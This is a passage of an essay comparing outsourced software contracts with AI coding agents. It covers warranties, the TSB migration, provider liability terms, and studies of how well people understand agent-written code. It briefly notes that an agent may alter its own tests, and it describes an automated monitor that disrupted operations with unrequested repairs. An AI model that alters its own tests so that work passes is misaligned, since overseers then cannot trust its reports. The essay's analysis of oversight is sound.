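| Fixed price, no warranty | Gains $2,000 | Loses $36,000 |
| Fixed price, 90-day warranty | Loses $4,000 | Loses $30,000 |
| Fixed price, 90-day warranty, damages up to $20,000 | Loses $24,000 | Loses $10,000 |

The first two rows are identical because a fixed price covers the work only up to acceptance. If the acceptance tests had caught the defect, the fixed-price supplier would have spent $4,000 of its own money on the repair, while the hourly supplier would still have billed $6,000.

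Holding back a tenth of the price until the warranty ends doesn't change these figures, but it makes the warranty easier to enforce. A supplier that refuses a $4,000 repair would forfeit $12,000. The two sides can still dispute whether the problem is a defect or a new requirement, as the FBI and SAIC did.

Suppose that $3,000 of extra testing would have cut the chance of this defect from 20% to 5%. The testing would be worth doing, because it would save the two parties an average of $5,100, which is 15% of their combined $34,000 loss. But a fixed-price supplier with only a warranty to honour would save just 15% of $4,000, or $600, so it has no financial reason to run the tests. The damages clause raises its saving to $3,600, which is more than the tests cost. The prospect of losing a follow-up contract worth $20,000 in profit would have the same effect without legal action. An hourly supplier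 would willingly run the tests if the insurer ordered them, but has little reason to worry if nobody does.

### Did fixed prices produce better software?

In *The role of contracts on quality and returns to quality* (2010), Gopal and Koka analysed 100 projects by a leading Indian supplier. Fixed-price projects had higher quality than hourly ones, and higher quality was associated with higher profit only under a fixed price. That fits the example, since a fixed-price supplier pays for its own rework and an hourly supplier can bill for it. Gopal and Koka argue that suppliers put better-trained people on contracts where the supplier bears the most risk.

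If so, some of the advantage came from giving other clients worse service. A supplier has a limited number of good programmers, and those it moves to a fixed-price project can't work on an hourly one. A single client could gain by insisting on a fixed price, but if every client did so, the average quality might hardly change.

Hourly clients also seem to have gotten better work when both sides were flexible. In *The Asymmetric Benefits of Relational Governance*, the same researchers examined 61 fixed-price and 44 hourly projects by a supplier in Bangalore. They measured how flexible the client and supplier had been about matters such as payment, warranties, testing and disputes. Flexibility was associated with higher quality only in the hourly projects, and with higher supplier profit only in the fixed-price ones. It seems to have benefited each party under the type of contract that put that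 party at most risk.

In that study, the supplier's own managers, who were financially responsible for the projects, rated their quality. Only 46 of the 105 projects had defect counts. Among those, projects with more defects got lower ratings, which gives the ratings some support. But the managers rated fixed-price projects higher than hourly ones with similar size, duration and defect counts. They may have noticed merits that the counts missed, or judged the fixed-price projects more kindly.

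Nobody assigned the contracts at random. Gopal and colleagues (2003) found in *Contracts in Offshore Software Development* that uncertain requirements, team size and staff shortages helped explain which contract the parties chose in 93 projects by an Indian supplier. Jobs with unclear requirements would probably have produced worse software under any contract, so if they more often went ahead on hourly terms, hourly contracts could be linked to worse software without causing it. Jørgensen and Grov's small experiment with freelancers did not clearly favour either type of contract.

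Even under a fixed-price contract, the client and supplier sometimes renegotiated who would pay for an overrun. Banerjee and Duflo (2000), in *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting*, collected data on 230 projects by 125 Indian software firms. Both the original contract and the renegotiated outcome varied with characteristics of the firm that plausibly reflected its reputation. In the lecture slides *Firms/Contracts Lecture 1*, the economist Olken draws a related implication from theory, that sellers may have to accept a loss at first to establish a relationship. A supplier that absorbs an overrun may therefore be investing in future sales.

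The best contract also depends on the job. According to the mathematical model in *Design and Analysis of Contracts for Software Outsourcing*, fixed prices often suit simple projects with short development times, while hourly contracts work well for complex ones if the client can audit the work efficiently. In theory, a contract that ties payment to measured quality can do as well as if the client could see everything the supplier did, but somebody has to measure the quality.

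### The TSB migration

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, had contracts that made its supplier liable for failures. It had been renting its computer systems from its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell took it over in 2015, TSB hired Sabis, Sabadell's IT business, to build and run a replacement. Sabis relied on 85 other companies, with which TSB had no direct contracts for this work.

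The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) on TSB's chief information officer describes how assurances reached the board. On 4 April 2018, less than three weeks before the switch, Sabis asked four critical subcontractors to confirm that they were ready. The next day, after three had replied, Sabis wrote to TSB that it felt "comfortable" that the remaining tests would give no cause for concern. Three of the four eventual confirmations had caveats about unfinished tasks or tests. TSB didn't receive the first three replies at the time, and it never checked whether Sabis had examined them critically.

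The chief information officer, who had previously run Sabis's Spanish company, didn't ask for an updated letter. On 17 April the officer attested in a single paragraph that Sabis was prepared, adding, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The memorandum recommending the migration ran to 972 pages, but the board's papers did not include Sabis's letter. Sabis had turned its subcontractors' qualified expectations into a statement of confidence, and the officer then turned that statement into an assurance, each dropping some of the qualifications. Qualifications could be lost in a similar way when one coding agent summarises the reports of several others.

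TSB also dropped a planned test of the new system with both of its data centres running together, which might have exposed the main fault. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), TSB's IT staff informally accepted a proposal from Sabis to test only one centre, and neither documented the decision nor escalated it. After the migration, configuration errors across the two centres caused online and mobile banking sessions to fail.

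TSB switched systems over the weekend of 20–22 April. The customer data moved successfully, but disruption affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve it fully. Returning to the Lloyds system was practically impossible.

TSB's board commissioned a review from the law firm Slaughter and May, which concluded that Sabis had not been ready to operate the platform. According to Computer Weekly's *TSB neglected to assess capabilities of main IT provider*, TSB had not assessed Sabis as it would an outside supplier because Sabis belonged to the same group. Tech Monitor reports that the lawyers counted 4,424 defects open when the system went live. TSB counted 4,396 but argued that only 98 of them applied to the migration. The lawyers replied that TSB had wrongly excluded whole categories of defects.

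TSB's (2019) response to the review defended the board's decision by citing nine successful rehearsals and early transitions, a pilot with more than 1,600 employees, and written and oral assurances from suppliers. It said a key cause of the failure was that the data centres, which were supposed to be identical, were configured inconsistently. This is a weak defence of relying on assurances, because testing both centres might have found the inconsistency.

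The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) imposed a £29.75 million fine on the client, TSB, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) added £18.9 million. The PRA also fined TSB's chief information officer £81,620 for relying too heavily on Sabis's confirmation, though it made no finding of dishonesty.

TSB's *Annual Report and Accounts 2018* put the cost of that year's disruption at £330.2 million and recorded a provisional agreement to recover £153.0 million from its supplier, Sabis, for breach of contract. Because the contracts capped Sabis's liability, TSB expected to recover less than half of its losses from Sabis, even with a damages clause and a supplier able to pay.

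TSB is a hard case for contractual penalties because Sabadell owned both TSB and Sabis. The £153.0 million only moved a loss from one part of the group to another, and the group stood to bear the whole cost of a failure, which is more than most outside suppliers would risk. Sabis had strong reasons to want the migration to succeed, and it failed anyway. A penalty can discourage a supplier from knowingly cutting corners, but it does much less to prevent faults that the supplier wrongly believes are absent.

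### What the sellers of agents promise

A coding agent has no money to lose, so any incentive has to work through the company that sells it. The main providers accept little responsibility for whether the code works. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, Anthropic gives business customers no warranty on its services or on the services' outputs and actions. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* also disclaim responsibility for third-party features that a customer chooses to use through the service.

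According to ConductAtlas' summary, *OpenAI Business Terms*, a customer can recover at most what it paid OpenAI in the previous twelve months, and both sides exclude indirect and consequential damages. Fees are non-refundable by default. A client that pays by usage is therefore in much the same position as one that pays by the hour, since it pays for failed attempts and for the corrections.

Copyright gets more attention. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* describes a mutual indemnity for intellectual property, under which each side agrees to cover certain claims that outsiders bring against the other. OpenAI's *Service Terms* warn that code from its Codex agent may be subject to other people's licences. The insurer might get help from Anthropic under the indemnity if somebody accused it of using copied code, but it would probably bear the loss alone if the code paid insurance claims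 twice.

An agent might repair the payments module for a few dollars in fees and an hour or two of a reviewer's time. A promise of free repairs, worth $6,000 to the insurer when people wrote the code, would then be worth very little. The losses would still be $30,000, so only a promise to pay damages would give the provider a substantial stake.

A liability cap tied to fees makes that stake small too. Baumann and colleagues recorded a median fee of $2.71 per 100 lines. At that rate, an insurer whose agents write 6,000 lines a day, 250 days a year, would pay about $41,000 a year. If OpenAI were the provider, it would be liable for at most that amount for the year's software.

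Human suppliers' liability caps were not always higher in proportion to their fees. TSB expected £153.0 million from Sabis, about three fifths of the £249.0 million payable under the migration contract that year. But Sabis's fees were so large that even three fifths of them was a substantial sum. Agents have made code much cheaper to produce, but its failures cost no less than before, so a year's fees now cover less of the harm that the code can do.

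ConductAtlas records that OpenAI changed its terms for Dots, its personal agents, on 30 September 2026. The terms require users to give the agents clear instructions, set limits and monitor what they do, and make users liable for the transactions the agents make. Dots aren't coding agents, but the terms show that one large provider prefers users to bear the loss.

The law may help some people harmed by faulty software. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive protects individuals and doesn't cover a company's business losses, so the insurer couldn't use it to recover the duplicate payments. A British insurer also couldn't easily blame its agent if a regulator investigated. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises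 insurers as well as banks, wrote in its notice on TSB's chief information officer that senior managers cannot outsource their responsibilities.

### Can competition replace penalties?

Providers do lose something when their agents write bad code, because customers can leave. TSB could not practically return to its old system once it had migrated, and an ordinary outsourcing client would have needed months to replace its supplier. The insurer can give the same task to two agents in an afternoon and move its work to the better one the next day. A provider also sells the same model to many customers, so if a new version writes noticeably worse code, the provider could lose far more revenue than any single client could claim in damages.

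Competition may even correct one fault of outsourcing. A supplier with few good programmers had to choose which clients got them, and a client paying by the hour could get the weaker ones. A provider of coding agents can run as many copies of its best model as its computing power allows, so giving that model to one customer need not leave another with a weaker one.

All of this works only for quality that customers can see. An agent that is slow, expensive or unable to finish a task will lose business quickly. A fault like the duplicate payments may appear months later, after the provider has replaced the model, and the insurer may not know whether the model, the software around it or the insurer's own instructions caused it. A provider also learns little about hidden defects from customers who accept nearly everything, as the developers in Hua's study did. On vWorker, suppliers competed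 hard for ratings that turned out to be a poor measure of their work.

Competition also cannot make the agent's provider take more care over a job on which a mistake would be unusually expensive. A human supplier's manager who knew about the damages clause could order $3,000 of extra tests for the payments module, but nobody at the agent's provider knows that the module exists. The provider can respond to lost customers by improving its next model, which should reduce faults on average. Only the insurer can take more care over a particular job, by paying for more checks.

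So the provider loses little from bad work overall, and almost nothing from a single bad job. A client can partly fix this by hiring a company that uses agents but sells finished software at a fixed price, with a warranty and damages. If such a company accepted full liability for the $30,000 loss, it would save money by running the extra tests. It would have to add at least $4,500 to its price: $3,000 for the tests and $1,500 for the 5% chance that the defect got through anyway.

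The insurer could run the same tests itself and bear the same average loss. Paying another company to take the risk makes sense if that company is better at checking, or if the insurer couldn't afford an occasional loss much larger than $30,000. Even then, the insurer should keep some of its acceptance tests hidden.

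## What the client must still understand

Someone on the insurer's staff has to think of a test before the insurer can keep it hidden. A claims handler can say that separated couples should lose access to each other's reports, but it probably takes someone with technical knowledge to ask what happens when a dropped connection causes a payment request to arrive twice.

The client still needs to understand the software long after writing the specification. When a delivery arrives, the client has to judge whether the evidence that it works covers the likely failures. Later, it has to predict how a change to one part will affect the others. If the supplier leaves or doubles its price, the client has to run the software itself or teach a new supplier how it works.

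### The client's extra costs

*Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs between Software Projects Offshored to India* (Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl, 2008) studied six projects that a large German financial company had given to Indian suppliers. The extra costs were the time and effort the company spent, beyond its payments to the suppliers, on specifying and designing the software, passing on knowledge, checking the suppliers' work, and coordinating everyone involved. The company hadn't recorded the hours, so the researchers rated each project's extra costs from 27 interviews.

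| Project | Knowledge of the client needed | Client's extra costs |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the current-account system | High | High |
| Building a billing system for corporate payments | High | High |
| Maintaining an old payments platform | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Maintaining a customised package at a subsidiary | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Maintaining access software for corporate customers | Medium | Low |
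| Building a web portal | Low to medium | Low to medium |

The current-account project replaced systems that had grown over almost 30 years and contained business rules that the business unit itself had forgotten. The company had expected the supplier to do 60% of the work, but according to one manager, the company's own staff ended up doing 70%. They built their own technical version to check whether the supplier's was right. On the billing system, the company eventually took back every task except programming.

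Costs were low for the corporate access software partly because two of the supplier's staff had already worked on a related project for the company. Staff turnover raised costs. On the billing project, one person at the supplier left after acquiring valuable knowledge, and elsewhere the company's staff had to explain the same things to each newcomer.

Dibbern and colleagues found little sign that the company was mainly paying to guard against dishonest suppliers. The suppliers' programmers were mostly willing but didn't understand the business, and a damages clause would not have given them that understanding. The study covers only one client and relies on subjective ratings, so it doesn't show how large such costs usually are.

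A coding agent is like a supplier with complete staff turnover, because a new session has only the information that somebody has written down or that it can find in the files. The client can easily repeat an explanation, since the agent can read the same document every time. But the client still has to know what belongs in that document and notice when the agent has misunderstood it.

### Taking the work back

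Companies that brought outsourced work in-house (backsourcing) found out how much they still knew. *Backsourcing of Software Development* (Molléri, Lassenius and Jørgensen, 2021) reviewed 17 papers describing 26 cases, only six of them about software development. Poor quality was the most common reason for leaving a supplier, with 12 mentions, followed by high costs with 11. In the six software cases, a bad relationship with the supplier was mentioned four times and poor quality three times, while cost was not mentioned.

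The review lists a lack of in-house capability, with five mentions, as an argument against taking work back from a supplier. It does not list lost knowledge among the reasons for doing so. A client that has forgotten how its software works may therefore stay with a supplier it dislikes. One telecom company taught its supplier how to make a product, later found that only the supplier still had the expertise, and had to pay a huge sum to take the work back.

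Companies that brought their software work back in-house needed much more than the code. They hired the supplier's employees, recruited and trained others, set up their own systems, and arranged for people to work alongside those who knew the software. One company with 150,000 employees ended its contract early and had to postpone new development because it lacked the staff. A government body ran a pilot and wrote a detailed transition plan, but the attempt failed because its operations depended too heavily on the supplier, and it went back to the original arrangement.

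Changing suppliers raised similar problems. *Onshore to Near-Shore Outsourcing Transitions* (Raza, Clear and MacDonell, 2015) examines Novopay, a project to replace the payroll system for New Zealand's schools. Since 1996, the old supplier had modified its system so much that it was practically a separate product. The additions were poorly documented and written in COBOL, a language few available programmers knew. The new supplier needed the education ministry's experts to answer questions, but they were often unavailable, which delayed approvals. After the launch, the new system made errors in staff pay. The ministry had changed its software, supplier and business processes at once, so missing knowledge was only one of several possible causes.

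A client that uses agents would find some of this easier, because it already holds the code and a different agent can start reading it within minutes. But there may be no human authors to hire. If the reasons for a design were only in an agent's session and nobody saved them, the client may have no one to ask.

### What people learn from an agent's code

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues tested whether people understand code that an agent has written for them. They gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Half used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and offered only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, which is now an old model.

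The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. All the students then answered questions about their own code, seeing only the pieces shown in the questions.

| Question about the student's own code | Correct with agent | Correct with chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in it? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two equivalent pieces comes from it? | 59% | 96% |
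| What is this piece for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

The gap was largest on the second question, where guessing would give 50%, but a supervisor can manage without recognising the exact wording of a program. Knowing what a piece is for matters more, and the gap there was still 23 percentage points. The groups were level on the last question, which is closest to what maintenance requires. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the last question may have been too easy, or that people who work with agents still learn how a program behaves.

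Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button to their game, with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent scored about 4 points higher (95% confidence interval −16 to +24), so most of their advantage had gone. In the researchers' statistical model, starting from better code gained them about 18 points, understanding it less well lost them about 20, and other differences added about 6. That breakdown is less certain than the overall comparison, because the researchers could assign students to a tool at random but not to a level of understanding.

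The extension task also does not closely resemble a client's situation, because a client will seldom have to work without any agent. When Fable 5 was suspended, most of its users switched to another model. For most clients, weaker understanding matters more when they judge whether an agent's change is right.

A trial by Anthropic instead measured how much 52 mostly junior engineers learned about an unfamiliar Python library while using it. According to *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a blog post with the same title as Balepur's paper, engineers with AI help averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, while those without it averaged 67%.

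*From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026) reports a study in which 24 developers worked on tasks in a codebase that was new to them. Compared with an assistant that worked alongside them, an agent cut the average completion time by 62% but did not significantly improve correctness. The developers also shifted from actively collaborating to passively supervising. *Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026) argues that such delegation removes incidental learning, the informal knowledge that developers pick up while working through a problem. For example, a developer who spends a day looking for the cause of a duplicate payment learns a lot about the payments module. If an agent finds the fault in ten minutes, its supervisor learns only what the agent reports.

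### An operator who could not read the code

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a client with much less technical knowledge than any of these participants. An operator with no formal training in software engineering used coding agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice. The platform, which was in real use, handles scheduling and payroll and helps with note-taking.

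The operator described each feature and approved the agent's plan. The agent's code then had to pass the project's tests, and a separate agent reviewed it in a fresh session. The operator tried the feature on a private copy of the platform before approving its release. Agents could not reach the live data. Other agents occasionally audited the whole system. The operator asked models from several companies for independent advice on difficult decisions.

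To check a passing test, the operator had the original fault deliberately recreated to see whether the test would then fail. Confirmed problems led to searches for similar ones and, where appropriate, to new tests. Ferris and Bonilla compared the accumulated checks with four public lists of security concerns and rules, and found that the checks covered 69 of 84 items and missed 15. That is a respectable result for someone without training, but it shows only that relevant checks existed, not that the platform was secure.

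Trying out features worked well for anything the operator could see on the screen. The failures were in parts that only software could observe:

- Several backup monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running without raising an alarm.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so missing checks vanished from the total.
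- A monitor mistook long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

The faulty pass rate is easy to overlook. Suppose 20 of the insurer's 100 checks have silently stopped running, and 78 of the other 80 pass. The report would show a pass rate of 97.5%, although only 78 of the 100 checks had passed.

The operator didn't need to read code to find any of these faults, but did need some idea of how checks go wrong. Someone who doesn't know that backups often fail may accept a green light for months without asking to see a backup restored on a spare machine. The reviewing agents couldn't fully make up for gaps in the operator's knowledge. They also came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have been prone to missing the same problems.

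Ferris and Bonilla don't count how many defects the reviewing agents caught or missed. The operator helped create the system under study, which could make the account too favourable. The account still shows that a person without software training can run such a platform and find some serious faults in its supervision, but it can't show how many faults remain.

### Managers who do not read the code

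A manager could reasonably reply that hardly anyone in charge of a large system has read all of it. In *15+ years of working with coding agents*, Rahien recalls losing track of individual lines in the database RavenDB once its team had grown to between five and ten full-time developers. Rahien had written most of the code until then, and found it frustrating to wait days for work that seemed to need two hours. Progress seemed to stall for a while, but within a month or two several teams finished at once and delivered far more than Rahien could have written alone. Some of the work differed from what Rahien would have done, but it wasn't wrong.

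Rahien now works with Claude in much the same way, writing the high-level design and reviewing the results. The code comes back within minutes, while the design is still fresh in Rahien's mind, so mistakes are easier to spot than when a colleague returns work days later.

Programming has been through a similar change before. Ferris and Bonilla point out that FORTRAN, an early programming language, replaced much handwritten machine code with automatic translation. Checking every translated instruction became impractical, so engineers developed test suites and proofs for the translators. Few programmers today could read the machine code their programs become, but this doesn't make their programs worse. The comparison has limits because a translator starts from an exact program, while an agent has to guess at whatever the request leaves out and may also alter its own tests.

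The case for not reading the code also depends on somebody else understanding it. On Rahien's team, each part of the system had a developer who knew it and could be called into a meeting. Rahien also knew the system's design from years of building it, and still reviews what Claude produces. The healthcare operator had no such developers and no such knowledge of the design. Managers have long answered for code they never read, as TSB's chief information officer did, but they usually had people who could read it for them.

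An agent can partly fill that role by explaining code on request. It can trace a payment through dozens of files faster than most colleagues could. But it can't recover unrecorded reasons from the code, such as why claims stay open for sixty days when thirty would be simpler. The agents in Xu and colleagues' study answered questions well, but the questions were about sessions still in progress. An agent that opens the same project a year later may have only the code.

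The person asking also has to recognise a wrong explanation, and the safest way is often to test it. If an agent says the system ignores repeated payment requests, the insurer can send the same request twice on a test system and count the payments. This takes almost no programming skill, but someone has to think to ask about repeated requests.

### Ways of keeping knowledge

The easiest precaution is to record important decisions with their reasons. A useful entry might read: "Claims stay open for sixty days because many customers reply by post. Ask the claims department before shortening this." The healthcare operator's agents reread a rulebook at the start of every session, which carried lessons from one session to the next. Novopay's undocumented additions suggest what happens without such records. No study seems to have measured how much such records help people understand agents' code,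 and more text is not always better. Among the students who used the agent in Balepur and colleagues' experiment, those whose code had a larger share of comments understood it less well, as did those with longer code. That may be because complicated programs tend to have more comments, but the finding is still a reason to ask agents for short, simple code.

Writing some parts by hand has the best evidence behind it, because the students were randomly assigned and those who had to write their own code understood it better. It is also the slowest method. Those students wrote nearly everything, so the experiment doesn't show how much a person would learn about a whole system by writing a tenth of it. If the insurer tries this, it should probably choose parts where a misunderstanding would do the most harm, such as the rules for payments.

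The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. In Anthropic's trial, the engineers who asked follow-up questions or requested explanations understood the library better. But among Balepur and colleagues' agent users, the six who asked the agent to explain the project averaged 64% on the comprehension questions, the lowest of any group by style of request, while those who phrased their requests in terms of the code itself averaged 74%. People chose their own styles in both studies, so neither shows whether explanations help. Some people may have asked for an explanation because they were already lost.

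Careful review was also linked to better understanding. Students who accepted the agent's edits file by file averaged 78%, compared with 62% for those who accepted them automatically. The file-by-file group also knew more about web development beforehand, and still understood their code less well than the average student with the chatbot.

The German financial company made better use of explanations. Its suppliers' staff rarely admitted to being confused, so it had them present what they had understood, which revealed misunderstandings. The insurer could do the same with its own reviewers. Before approving a change to the payments module, a reviewer would explain it to a colleague without using the agent's summary, or predict how the module will handle an unusual claim and then run it to check. This is untested with agents, but it would at least expose a reviewer who has only skimmed the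 change.

The insurer doesn't need this depth of knowledge everywhere. If a form is badly laid out, an agent can rebuild it without anyone knowing how the old one worked. For payments, permissions and personal data, the insurer should have at least two people who can explain the design, in case one leaves. A company in Molléri and colleagues' review similarly trained a backup person for every position.

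The insurer could also rehearse taking the work back. Twice a year, it would give someone an old fault in the payments module, along with the code and the decision records, and ask them to find the cause using an agent from a different provider. They would then have to explain the repair and what else it might affect. If they couldn't, the insurer could rebuild the missing knowledge while the system was still running normally.
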